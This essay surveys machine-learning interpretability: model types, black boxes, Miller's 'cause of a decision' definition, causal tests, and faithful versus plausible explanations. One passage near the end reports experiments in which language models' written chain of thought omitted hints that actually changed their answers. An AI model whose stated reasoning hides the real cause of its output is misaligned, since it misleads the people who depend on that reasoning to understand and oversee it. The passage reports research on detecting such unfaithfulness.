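# Interpretability as Understanding the Cause of a Decision: Opaqueness, Number of Parts and the Case of Neural Networks

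## Models, decisions and black boxes

Interpretability concerns whether people can understand why a machine learning program gave the output it did. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive patterns from data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "interpretability" both for the study of how to understand these programs' decisions and for the design of programs whose decisions are easy to understand. Interpretability matters in practice because organisations use machine learning for credit scoring, medical diagnosis and hiring, and a bank customer who gets a low credit limit will usually want to know why.

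A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. The description consists of input features, which are quantities such as a person's income or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. According to Google's introductory material on machine learning, a simple project might use a single feature and a sophisticated one might use millions. Credit datasets are usually near the low end of this range. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) uses a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers with ten input features, including monthly income and the number of times a borrower had previously been 30 to 59 days late with a payment. Each record also has a label, which is what the model should predict, in this case whether the borrower defaulted.

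Training is a calculation that uses such records to set the model's parameters, the numbers on which its outputs depend. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. One parameter multiplies age, another multiplies years of schooling, and the "learning" in machine learning is finding good values for them. A person chooses the general form of the model, but nobody picks the values by hand, so the people who built a model may be unable to say why it gave a particular output.

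Researchers call a model's output a decision, even if it has no consequences. A refused loan is a decision, and so is the label "cat" on a photograph or the next word in a language model's sentence. The term does not imply that the model deliberates. In lending, a decision often has two stages: the model estimates the probability of default, and the lender refuses applicants whose probability is above some threshold. Explaining a refusal therefore requires explaining both the threshold, which a person may have chosen, and the probability, which the model computed using its parameters.

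### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a parameter, its weight, and adds up the results. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, apply a range of methods to one task, the prediction of mortgage defaults. Leaving out an error term, their linear model has the form

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where y is the chance of default, each x is an input feature, each b is a weight and b₀ is a constant. To account for one refusal, a loan officer can write out the terms. Suppose that an applicant's credit score lowers the total by 0.20 and her late payments raise it by 0.35: the late payments outweighed the score. As Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, point out, the sign of each contribution gives its direction and the magnitude gives its influence.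 The weights alone are a poorer guide, since they depend on units (the weight on income is a thousand times smaller if the bank records income in dollars and not in thousands of dollars). Islam and colleagues add that when several features are correlated, nobody can determine the separate influence of each.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The tree in Islam and colleagues' mortgage example starts with the borrower's credit score, which runs from 300 to 850. If the score is above 748, the tree predicts that the borrower will not default. If it is 748 or below, a second test checks whether the borrower is behind on current payments. The tree predicts default for borrowers who are behind and no default for the rest. It has only two tests and three end points, so a reader can trace any borrower through it in a few seconds. A borrower who is behind on payments and has a score of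 740 can also work out from the cutoff that nine more points would have changed the prediction.

A rule list consists of IF-THEN statements in a fixed order, and the first statement whose conditions hold supplies the output. The mortgage tree can be written as this list: IF the score is above 748, THEN no default; otherwise, IF the borrower is behind with payments, THEN default; otherwise, no default. Any decision tree converts into rules in this way, because each path from the top to an end point is one rule. The second statement in the list mentions only late payments, but it applies only to people with scores of 748 or less, because the first statement covers everyone else. To understand the fortieth rule in a list, a reader has to remember that the previous thirty-nine did not apply. Guidotti and colleagues note that, for this reason, ordered lists may be harder to interpret than free-standing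 rules.

A neural network computes weighted sums, as a linear model does, but it computes many of them and feeds the results into further sums. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input features, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it, and the last layer produces the result, such as a probability of default.

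The network needs ReLU or something like it between its layers. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without a non-linear step all the layers would be equivalent to one linear model. With ReLU, a unit can contribute to the result for some applicants and not for others, so the effect of income on the prediction can differ from one applicant to the next. The network's parameters are all of its weights and biases. Income has one weight in the linear credit model, but in a network it typically has a separate weight in every unit of the first layer, and each unit's output mixes income with the other features. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications.

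### What makes a model a black box

People call a model a black box when they can put cases in and get decisions out but cannot understand how the model reaches those decisions. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen publications. One, from Guidotti and colleagues, covers both models whose internals are unknown to the observer and models whose internals are known but "uninterpretable by humans". Another, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, similarly distinguishes functions that are proprietary from functions that are too complicated for anybody to comprehend.

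Northpointe keeps secret the model behind COMPAS, its commercial score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The formula behind a secret score could be quite short, and publishing it would then remove most of the difficulty of understanding it. Credit scores raise the same issue. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points across three large American credit bureaus. They infer that the three scoring systems either have different, undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. A consumer who cannot inspect the formulas has little chance of finding out which.

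Publishing a large neural network would help much less. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for one, because researchers understand the mathematical operations and can easily look at every parameter. But they lack a connection between those millions of numbers and the concepts people care about, such as why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

Much smaller models can cause a related problem. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) examines a loan-default model consisting of a single equation that multiplies together forty-two input features, each raised to its own power. The power for total interest received is 1.19, for instance, and the power for the last payment is −0.85. Predicted risk rises with a feature if its power is positive and falls if its power is negative. Nothing in the equation is secret and each power has a readable meaning, but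 there are forty-two of them. The paper reduces the equation to a rule over seven features, which keeps the direction of each effect but not its strength. Its results on four financial datasets suggest that many of the features contributed little, since removing the weakest barely reduced predictive performance.

Some authors treat being a black box as a matter of degree. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ranks models on a scale by how well a given person can understand their decision process from the model alone, and calls those at the very low end black boxes. The same model may therefore be a black box to a loan applicant and fairly clear to a statistician.

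### Understanding one decision, or all of them

Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Local interpretability only requires that a person can understand the reasons for one specific decision. The mortgage tree, with its three end points, allows both. A tree that is ten tests deep can have 1,024 end points, which few people could keep in mind at once, but any single refusal still depends on only ten tests. A refused applicant mostly needs local interpretability, whereas a regulator who suspects that a bank disadvantages some group of borrowers needs to know how the model behaves in general. Molnar would reserve the description "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, if for any.

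A short decision tree or a small linear model is its own explanation. For neural networks, people commonly use post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training, often with the help of a second, simpler model. For example, a bank could run its network on 10,000 past applications, record the outputs, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them. LIME, a widely used method, instead fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the black box's behaviour near a single case.

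The simple model may not be a good stand-in for the black box. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with what really happened (for example, who defaulted), from fidelity, which compares the simple model's outputs with those of the black box. If the bank's tree agrees with the network on 9,400 of the 10,000 applications, its fidelity is 94%, and for the other 600 applicants the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. Even when the two agree, they may do so for different reasons, as when the tree refuses an applicant because of late payments and the network because of the applicant's postcode. An explanation is called faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and high fidelity is not enough to establish that. *Methods Overview* is cautious about using LIME and similar methods to justify high-stakes decisions, because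 they are themselves a kind of model on top of the model.

Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified an equation for predicting loan defaults and found that fidelity to the original equation sometimes fell faster than predictive performance. The original equation was the predictive model itself, not a description of one, so they could measure directly what each simplification lost. A short rule can therefore remain useful for predicting defaults even when it describes the model it came from poorly.

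The distinction between post-hoc explanation and a model that people can understand directly is not entirely sharp. Molnar gives the example of a linear model, where multiplying each feature by its weight and subtracting that feature's average contribution across the data gives the Shapley values. Textbooks normally class these as a post-hoc method for dividing a prediction among the features.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

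Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Tim Miller, who draws on the social sciences to study explanation, equates them, as did the chapter *Interpretability* in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook. A later edition, as quoted by Zschech and colleagues, calls explainability the stronger term. Rudin distinguishes an interpretable model, whose form makes it useful or intelligible in its own right, from "explainable" machine learning, which uses a second model to explain a black box. The American standards institute NIST (2021) also argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements.

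Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability define the terms in conflicting ways. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for relating them to existing scientific knowledge. In Broniatowski's (2021) nearly opposite usage, quoted by Zschech and colleagues, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation gives the output a meaning in light of the user's goals and values. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed fifteen specialists in language software and found no consensus on how to define explainability. The sample is small, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports the same inconsistency across the research literature.

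Molnar, following Miller, defines interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", and this definition does not depend on how this dispute turns out. Two properties, opaqueness and the number of parts, are said to make a model uninterpretable, and some accounts credit both to Guidotti and colleagues. A model is opaque if its workings are hidden, or if they are visible but a reader can't make sense of them. Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, give the example of a trained network's weights, which they call a "big pile of incomprehensible noise". The number of parts is how many separate elements, such as weights, rules or tests, the model has. People apply the two properties mainly to the question of whether neural networks are uninterpretable.

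## The definition: its origin and what each word means

### Who wrote it

The chapter *Interpretability* in Molnar's textbook takes its definition, with one word changed, from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller defines a model's interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He credits the definition to Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, who wrote *Explanation and Justification in Machine Learning* (2017), a survey for a workshop on explainable AI at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

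Biran and Cotton's definition seems to have been rather different from Miller's. Rogha (2023), in *Explain To Decide*, quotes them as considering a system interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", and describes Miller's definition as an adaptation. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) attributes much the same wording to them. Their phrase is about how a system operates, whereas Miller's is about why it produced a particular output, and theirs lacks the words "degree", "cause" and "decision". Most likely, then, Miller wrote the sentence himself and took from Biran and Cotton the idea that interpretability depends on human understanding. Molnar's "a human" happens to restore Biran and Cotton's word, but he could equally have found it in Miller's introduction, which describes interpretability as how well a human could understand decisions in a given context.

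Later papers differ in whom they credit and how they word the definition. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites both works for the "observer" wording. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) also cites both, but writes "the causes of a prediction". *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) credits the "human" wording to Miller alone, while *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) credits it to Miller and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, and calls it one of the most quoted definitions of interpretability. Most of these variations are harmless, but the change from "cause" to "causes" matters because many decisions have no single cause.

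### Rival definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Their definition includes neither a cause nor a decision, so a clear chart of a model's general behaviour could satisfy it without showing a refused applicant anything about her own case. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* treats their definition as vaguer than Miller's but essentially consistent with it. That seems right only if the presentation must be true as well as understandable, which their wording does not require.

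A second rival definition replaces understanding with prediction. In Molnar's paraphrase, interpretability is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Molnar attributes this definition to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). *Foundations of Interpretable Models* adds that the user should predict correctly without undue effort. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) proposes a similar criterion, in which a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. The definition is attractive because researchers can score predictions. For example, they can show someone a hundred loan applications, ask what the model will do with each, and count the correct answers.

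Zachary Lipton doubted that there was one thing to define. As *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports, he found that authors' motives and technical descriptions were so diverse that "interpretability" must refer to more than one concept. He separated post-hoc explanation from transparency, and divided transparency into three notions:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
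- **Decomposability** concerns the pieces. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For example, a mathematician may be able to prove that training a linear model will settle on one best set of weights.

A model can have one of Lipton's kinds of transparency without having the others. A linear credit model with 500 weights on plainly named features is decomposable, since each weight has a readable role, but its output would be tedious to calculate by hand. A model with three weights on three unnamed mixtures of income, age and debt is easy to simulate, but the person doing the calculation may not know what any of the numbers mean. Algorithmic transparency is even further from Miller's definition, because a guarantee about how training ends doesn't explain why the trained model refused a particular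 applicant. Lipton used these distinctions to question whether linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks.

*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* also matches Lipton's division to one in Biran and Cotton's survey, where "interpretable models" correspond to his transparent ones and "prediction interpretation and justification" corresponds to post-hoc explanation. Miller's definition covers both, since it doesn't specify whether the observer comes to understand by reading the model itself or by having someone explain it.

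Two other proposals differ over what interpretability is a property of. *What is Interpretability?* treats interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to make it easier to understand. For example, a formal explanation of one output from a program that classifies breast tissue may be too complex for most users, and interpreting it produces a second, easier explanation. On this account, a model is interpretable only in a derivative sense. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* treats interpretability as a property of the model that depends on how complex its structure is, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1. This is reasonable for a physicist who wants to understand a law, but it fits loan decisions less well. An applicant with an income of 35 needs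 to know whether the cutoff is 30 or 40, and two rules that differ only in this number have the same structure.

### Predicting a model without understanding it

A person can satisfy either the prediction definition or Miller's and fail the other, even though the prediction definition looks like a measurable version of Miller's. Suppose that a bank's network receives no information about how people apply. A clerk notices that it refuses nearly everybody who applies on paper, and she uses this pattern to predict 97 out of 100 outputs correctly. The cause of the refusals is that people who apply on paper tend to have short credit histories, and the length of the credit history is one of the network's input features. The network is highly interpretable to the clerk if interpretability means prediction, but barely interpretable to her if it means understanding the cause. She would expect an applicant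 to do better by filing the same information online, but the output would be the same.

A person can also understand the cause of a decision without being able to predict the next one easily. For example, a lender might select applications for a manual check by putting each application number through a long checksum formula and picking the ones whose result ends in 7. A programmer who has read the formula knows why it picked application 48,213, but she would need an hour of arithmetic to tell whether it will pick 48,214.

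*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) applies the prediction approach even to pairs of black boxes. Its formal definition counts one system as understanding the other on a given case if their outputs are within a tolerance δ of each other. Two networks trained on the same loan records would agree on most applicants and would therefore count as understanding each other, even if no person understood either. The paper also has a stricter version for systems whose intermediate results are visible, which compares the results at successive steps. The clerk would do badly on this version because she reaches "refusal" from "paper form", while the network reaches it from "short credit history".

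The clerk has a very good association but lacks causal knowledge. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* reports the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that explanation requires a causal model and is impossible at the level of association. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* identifies the emphasis on cause as the main difference between Miller's definition and the others.

### Degree

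Miller's definition treats interpretability as a matter of degree but gives no unit for measuring it, so we can't use it to give a decision tree and a network numerical scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses only a few features with one that classifies cases by comparing them to a few stored examples. Both models are small, but the size of one is counted in features and the size of the other in examples. They also ask whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class, such as rule lists, are equally interpretable. A list of four rules is obviously easier to understand than a list of four hundred.

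Rogha describes Bibal and Frénay's distinction between two ways of measuring interpretability. Researchers can compare models of the same type with a numerical measure, such as the number of end points in each of two trees. That number cannot be used to compare a tree with a linear model, which has no end points. To compare models of different types, researchers have to survey users about the form in which the models appear to them.

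### Human

Whether a model is interpretable depends on who assesses it. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* calls this person the judge and concludes that interpretability is subjective and domain-specific. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* adds that it also depends on the observer's goal. For example, a loan applicant wants to know what to change, while an auditor wants to know whether the bank treats two groups differently, so the same account of a decision may help only one of them.

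Whether a person can understand a decision also depends on how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision, which somebody must understand quickly, with scientific work, in which a user may spend hours on an explanation. A statistician could follow some decision trees if she had an afternoon, but not during a two-minute phone call.

Miller argues that the experts who understand decision-making models best are not in the right position to judge how useful explanations are to lay users. He and his colleagues had made the same complaint in *Explainable AI* (2017), warning in its subtitle of "inmates running the asylum". They submitted that paper to the same workshop as Biran and Cotton's survey. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) focuses instead on affected people, regulators and other outsiders who may want to contest a decision.

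The older word, "observer", is a little wider than "human", since an observer could be another program. The difference matters because the 2021 formal definition applies to any two information-processing systems and introduces human-interpretable models as a separate concept. Under Molnar's wording, a network that only other networks can understand is not interpretable.

### Understand

The definition does not specify what a person must do to show that she has understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tasks that could test this. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an explanation, an input and an output, and has to say what would need to change for the model to produce a different, specified output. The clerk would do well on forward simulation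 as long as the link between paper forms and short credit histories held. But she would fail the counterfactual task, because she would propose using a different form. Researchers have since given volunteers both kinds of task.

Other papers require more. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, understanding a decision process implies understanding the role of each parameter and feature and how they interact. For the mortgage tree, this means knowing what the cutoff of 748 does and why the second test applies only to borrowers at or below it. No one could do this by inspection for a network with a million weights. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* extends beyond the calculation to whether outsiders can query the model, whether its developers have released the parameters and code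 and documented the training, and whether somebody else could repeat that training. A person could know all of that and still be unable to say why the model refused her.

Whether someone understands a decision can depend on the standard used. Someone who has read only the first line of the mortgage tree can explain the prediction for a borrower with a score of 800. She understands that decision completely by a modest standard, but not by the stricter one, because she doesn't know there is a second test.

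### Decision

Miller uses "decision" broadly, to mean any output of an AI system. His definition is local because it concerns the cause of *a* decision. A regulator who understood why the model refused one applicant, or even fifty, could still know very little about how it treats the others.

Miller defines the interpretability of a *model*, but the observer understands a single output, and some outputs of a model can be harder to understand than others. The mortgage tree needs one test for a borrower with a score of 800 and two for a borrower with a score of 700. In a large tree, the number could range from two to thirty. The interpretability of the whole model could be judged by the average decision, the hardest one, or perhaps the ones with the most serious consequences, and Miller's definition does not specify which.

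Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people's purpose determines whether they need local or global understanding. They expect global understanding to be necessary for detecting bias and for science, for example when a researcher wants to know which features govern how galaxies form.

### Cause

"Cause" is the most important word in the definition. Miller begins with the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The word "some" matters because a full causal history has no natural stopping point. Miller remarks that the causes of physical events go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops.

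The causes of a loan refusal also go back a long way. They include the applicant's income and debt, the network's weights, the records the bank trained it on, the threshold a manager chose and the electricity supply. Most people would first test whether something is a cause by asking whether the refusal would have happened without it, and all of these pass that test. Understanding the cause of a decision can't mean knowing all of them.

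Miller draws two findings from psychology and philosophy about how people cope with this. One is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened *instead of* another, which he calls the foil, even when they leave the foil unstated. Suppose Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. Her being hot is a good explanation if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because she would have done that for the same reason.

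Miller also gives an example closer to machine learning, an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods (animals such as insects and spiders) by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. In the program's table, a beetle has six legs, two compound eyes, two wings and no stinger, and a spider has eight legs, eight eyes that are not compound and no wings. To explain without a foil why the program labelled a picture "beetle", one would have to go through every feature. To explain why it chose "beetle" and not "spider", one need only mention that the animal has six legs. If the foil were "fly", the number of legs would not help, since flies also have six. One could mention the number of eyes instead, because in the table a beetle has two and a fly has five.

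His other finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and usually select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. The foil narrows the choice, since anything the two cases have in common can be left out. A contrastive question can therefore be easier to answer than a plain one. The philosopher Peter Lipton (a different Lipton from the author of the three notions of transparency) pointed out that one can answer a contrastive question fully without knowing all the causes of what happened. But he also noted that if someone just asks "why P?", the obvious foil is "not P", and answering that does require all the causes of P.

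People who use software seem to ask contrastive questions. Miller cites user studies in which Lim and Dey found that "Why not …?" questions were common. He complains that most systems answer such questions without using the contrast. They give one complete explanation of what happened and another of what did not, and leave the person to find the difference.

A list of every multiplication that a network performed would be a complete account of how its inputs produced its output. Miller calls this causal attribution, and he argues that giving a person such a chain of causes does not amount to explaining anything to her. He adds that in AI, finding the causes is often the easiest part because they are formal and accessible. Anyone who has a network's file can look up its millions of numbers, but the definition requires that a person understand them, or understand the few that matter for her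 question.

### Testing a cause by changing it

One can find out which inputs matter by changing them and seeing whether the output changes. Miller credits David Hume with the idea that one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Interventionist theories turn this idea into a procedure by counting C as a cause of E if one can change E by intervening on C alone.

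There is some evidence that people reason in this way. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two colliding balls, one of which then went through a gate, narrowly missed it or missed it by a long distance. The participants had to judge what would have happened without the collision, while equipment tracked their eyes. They simulated the alternative, looking along the path the ball would have taken if the other had not hit it.

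We can only imagine the alternative for people and physical events, because we can't rerun the past, but we can easily test it on a model. An auditor can change the income on a refused application from 25 to 30, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the output changes, income made a difference for that applicant. The clerk could have tested her theory in the same way, by submitting one application both on paper and online. Researchers apply the same test inside a network by altering the output of particular units.

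Such a test finds causes of the model's output, which are not always causes in the world. An auditor who types in a higher income holds debt constant, but a real applicant who gets a higher-paid job may buy a more expensive house and borrow more. The test is still the right way to find out why the model made a decision, but it gives weaker support for advice about what a person should do.

### A refusal with two causes

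Changing one thing at a time can also fail completely, even on a rule that any child could follow. Suppose that a lender approves a loan if income is at least 30 and debt is under 10 (both in thousands of dollars), and refuses it otherwise. An applicant has an income of 25 and a debt of 15. The rule refuses her. Here is what happens when she changes one figure, and then both:

| Income | Debt | Output |
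|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | Refusal |
| 30 | 15 | Refusal |
| 25 | 9 | Refusal |
| 30 | 9 | Approval |

Raising her income alone would not change the refusal, because her debt would still be too high, and paying off her debt alone would not change it either, because her income would still be too low. By the simple test, neither her income nor her debt caused the refusal. Since the rule uses nothing else, the refusal would have no cause, which is absurd.

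The simple test fails for her because she had two separate problems, and either one was enough for a refusal. Miller describes the psychologist Harold Kelley's distinction between events with multiple necessary causes, all of which must be present, and events with multiple sufficient causes, any one of which is enough. Under this rule, an approval is the first kind of event and a refusal is the second. The simple test works for an approved applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 5, since making either figure bad enough would turn the approval into a refusal, but this gives two causes rather than one.

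Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of causes that deals with such cases. In Miller's informal summary, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions. The facts must be true and the event must have happened. There must be other values for those facts under which the event would not have happened. The set must also be minimal, meaning it contains no irrelevant facts.

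On this summary, the cause of the refusal is the pair of facts that her income was 25 and her debt was 15. Both facts are true, and the rule did refuse her. It would have approved her with an income of 30 and a debt of 9. The pair is also minimal, because neither fact on its own meets the second condition.

Halpern and Pearl's original mathematical definition gives a different answer, because it also allows the surrounding circumstances to be changed before a fact is tested. If her debt had been 9, her income would have decided the outcome, and an income of 25 would still have led to a refusal. Her income is therefore a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning with the roles reversed, so is her debt. The pair is no longer minimal, because a single fact is enough. Three sensible approaches thus give no cause, one joint cause and two separate causes respectively, although everyone can see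 exactly how the rule works.

Contrast doesn't help this applicant much. Every approved applicant has an income of at least 30 and a debt under 10, so she differs from all of them in both income and debt. Both figures remain in the explanation whichever approved applicant she chooses as the foil. Contrast would help someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 15, who differs from many approved applicants only in debt.

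The lender could tell her "Your debt was too high," which is true and enough to account for the refusal. But if she takes it as advice and pays off 6,000 dollars, the rule will refuse her again. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* proposes that an explanation should include the complete cause and nothing superfluous. In her case, what to include depends on what "cause" means. If it means what would have to change for an approval, debt alone is incomplete. If it means what was enough for the refusal, debt alone is complete and income is superfluous. The lender has to know which question she is asking, and a refused applicant probably wants to know what would have to change.

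The case also matters for methods of analysing models. Suppose a rule requires ten conditions and an applicant fails six of them. Changing one input at a time will have no effect, and neither will changing two or three at a time. The output changes only when all six change together, and there are 1,023 possible combinations of the ten inputs to try. It would be accurate to report that no single feature affected the decision, but wrong to conclude that the features were irrelevant.

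For these reasons, "the cause" in Miller's definition is best read as "the causes that answer the observer's question". The less famous version, which says "causes of a prediction", fits this reading slightly better.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A person may feel that she understands a decision because she has heard a satisfying explanation of it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces her and faithful if it describes what produced the output. Only a faithful explanation can help her understand the cause.

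Miller separates explanation from justification for a related reason. A justification gives grounds for thinking that a decision was good, but it need not describe how the system reached it. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise note that a feasible explanation may not correspond to any causal structure. They regard this mismatch as a warning sign that an explanation can reveal, although someone has to notice the mismatch first.

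*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* suggests that an explanation that fits people's intuitions may sometimes be better than an exact account of how the model reached its output, and that there may be no compromise between the two. This view has some merit, since a true account that nobody can follow doesn't produce understanding. But for an applicant who wants to contest a decision, an intuitive account that misdescribes the model is worse than none, because it leads her to object to something that didn't affect the decision.

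Many language models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer, but these steps may not be what caused the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by rearranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written steps usually gave other reasons for the choice.

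Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, the reasoning did so in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

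Both experiments are tests by intervention. The researchers changed one thing in the prompt and the answer changed, so they knew one of its causes without relying on what the model wrote. The results show that written reasoning can omit a cause that changed the answer, but they don't show that the written steps had no influence. A question with a planted hint may be unusually easy to answer without those steps. On a long calculation, a model might need its intermediate results, and a researcher could check by altering one and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are also well behind current models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to newer systems.

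A reader who finds a chain of thought clear and convincing may therefore predict the model's answer perfectly, because the chain ends with the answer, but still be wrong about why the model gave it.

### Whether the definition is too vague

The definition leaves so many words to interpretation that it may be impossible to show that a claim based on it is false. If one researcher calls a network interpretable and another disagrees, they may have different people, decisions and standards of understanding in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed in 2017 that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". *Position* (2026) is harsher, calling current research on interpretable AI ill-posed because the foundational work has not formalised the subject adequately. It includes Miller, Biran and Cotton, Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves in that work. Its full title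 calls for a definition in terms of symmetries, which are transformations that leave something unchanged.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* attempts a formal definition, called inference equivariance. Roughly, a model is interpretable to a person if she reaches the same result by reasoning about the input herself as the model does by processing it. The paper argues that this captures the definition of Kim and colleagues directly, and that it can also accommodate Miller's if the person's reasoning includes the model's concepts and parameters, which serve as the causes. This makes the definition more precise, but whether it captures "cause" depends on which inputs the test includes. The clerk would pass a test made up of ordinary applications, and would fail only if it included people with long credit histories who applied on paper.

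A more modest reply is that a working definition doesn't need to be formal. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls interpretability very subjective and hard to formalise, but adopts Miller's definition anyway as "simple, yet elegant". It uses the definition to compare models, counting one as more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. Molnar reads the definition the same way. Doshi-Velez and Kim also concede that the informal notions are reasonable within limits, since they at least look right to people, who are the relevant test subjects.

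This reply works for some comparisons. Nearly any observer, with nearly any standard of understanding, would find the two-test mortgage tree easier to understand than a network with a million weights, and no formal definition is needed to show that. The reply is less convincing when the two models differ less. A loan officer may find a tree with forty end points easier to understand than a linear model with ten weights, while a statistician finds the linear model easier, and then there is no single ranking. An experiment could settle such a case, but only once the observer, the decisions and the task were specified.

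A ranking also can't establish that a neural network is *uninterpretable*, because it only shows that the network is less interpretable than, say, a decision tree. To call the network uninterpretable, someone has to say how little understanding is too little, or identify a property that prevents understanding altogether.

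## What Guidotti and colleagues say about uninterpretable models

Some accounts name two properties that make a model uninterpretable, opaqueness and the number of parts, and credit both to the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues. But the survey's purpose was to sort the many methods for explaining black boxes, so that researchers could find the ones that deal with their particular problem. Its remarks on what makes a model uninterpretable are spread over several sections, and the preprint differs in places from the revised version published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in August 2018.

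### Their definition of interpretability

Guidotti and colleagues start from the Merriam-Webster entry for "interpret" and adopt a slightly reworded version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition rather than Miller's. They define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms to a ...". *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey from the following year, uses the cause-of-a-decision wording instead. Guidotti and colleagues do list causality among the other qualities a good model should have, but there it only means that controlled changes to the input affect the model's behaviour.

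They add that the definition assumes the terms of an explanation need no further explanation. A bank that tells an applicant her "revolving utilisation" was too high hasn't explained much if she has to ask what that is. They also describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker, which must be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision maker. Requiring accuracy only partly fills a gap in Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, because Guidotti and colleagues judge a proxy by its outputs alone.

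Guidotti and colleagues say that how interpretable a model is depends on three dimensions: whether people need to understand all of it or one decision, how much time they have, and how much they know. They note that specialists may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a smaller and sometimes more opaque one, which implies that a model with fewer parts can be more opaque. For example, a loan officer would probably rather have a credit model with forty weights on quantities she recognises than one with three weights on unnamed mixtures of them.

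Guidotti and colleagues also list three aims for an interpretable model: interpretability itself, accuracy, and fidelity to a black box. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) takes this list as the survey's account of what an interpretable model is. That reading seems too strong, because people can understand a decision tree that a bank trains directly on its own records, even though the tree imitates no black box and so has no fidelity to measure. A tree can also be easy to understand even if it is wrong about most borrowers.

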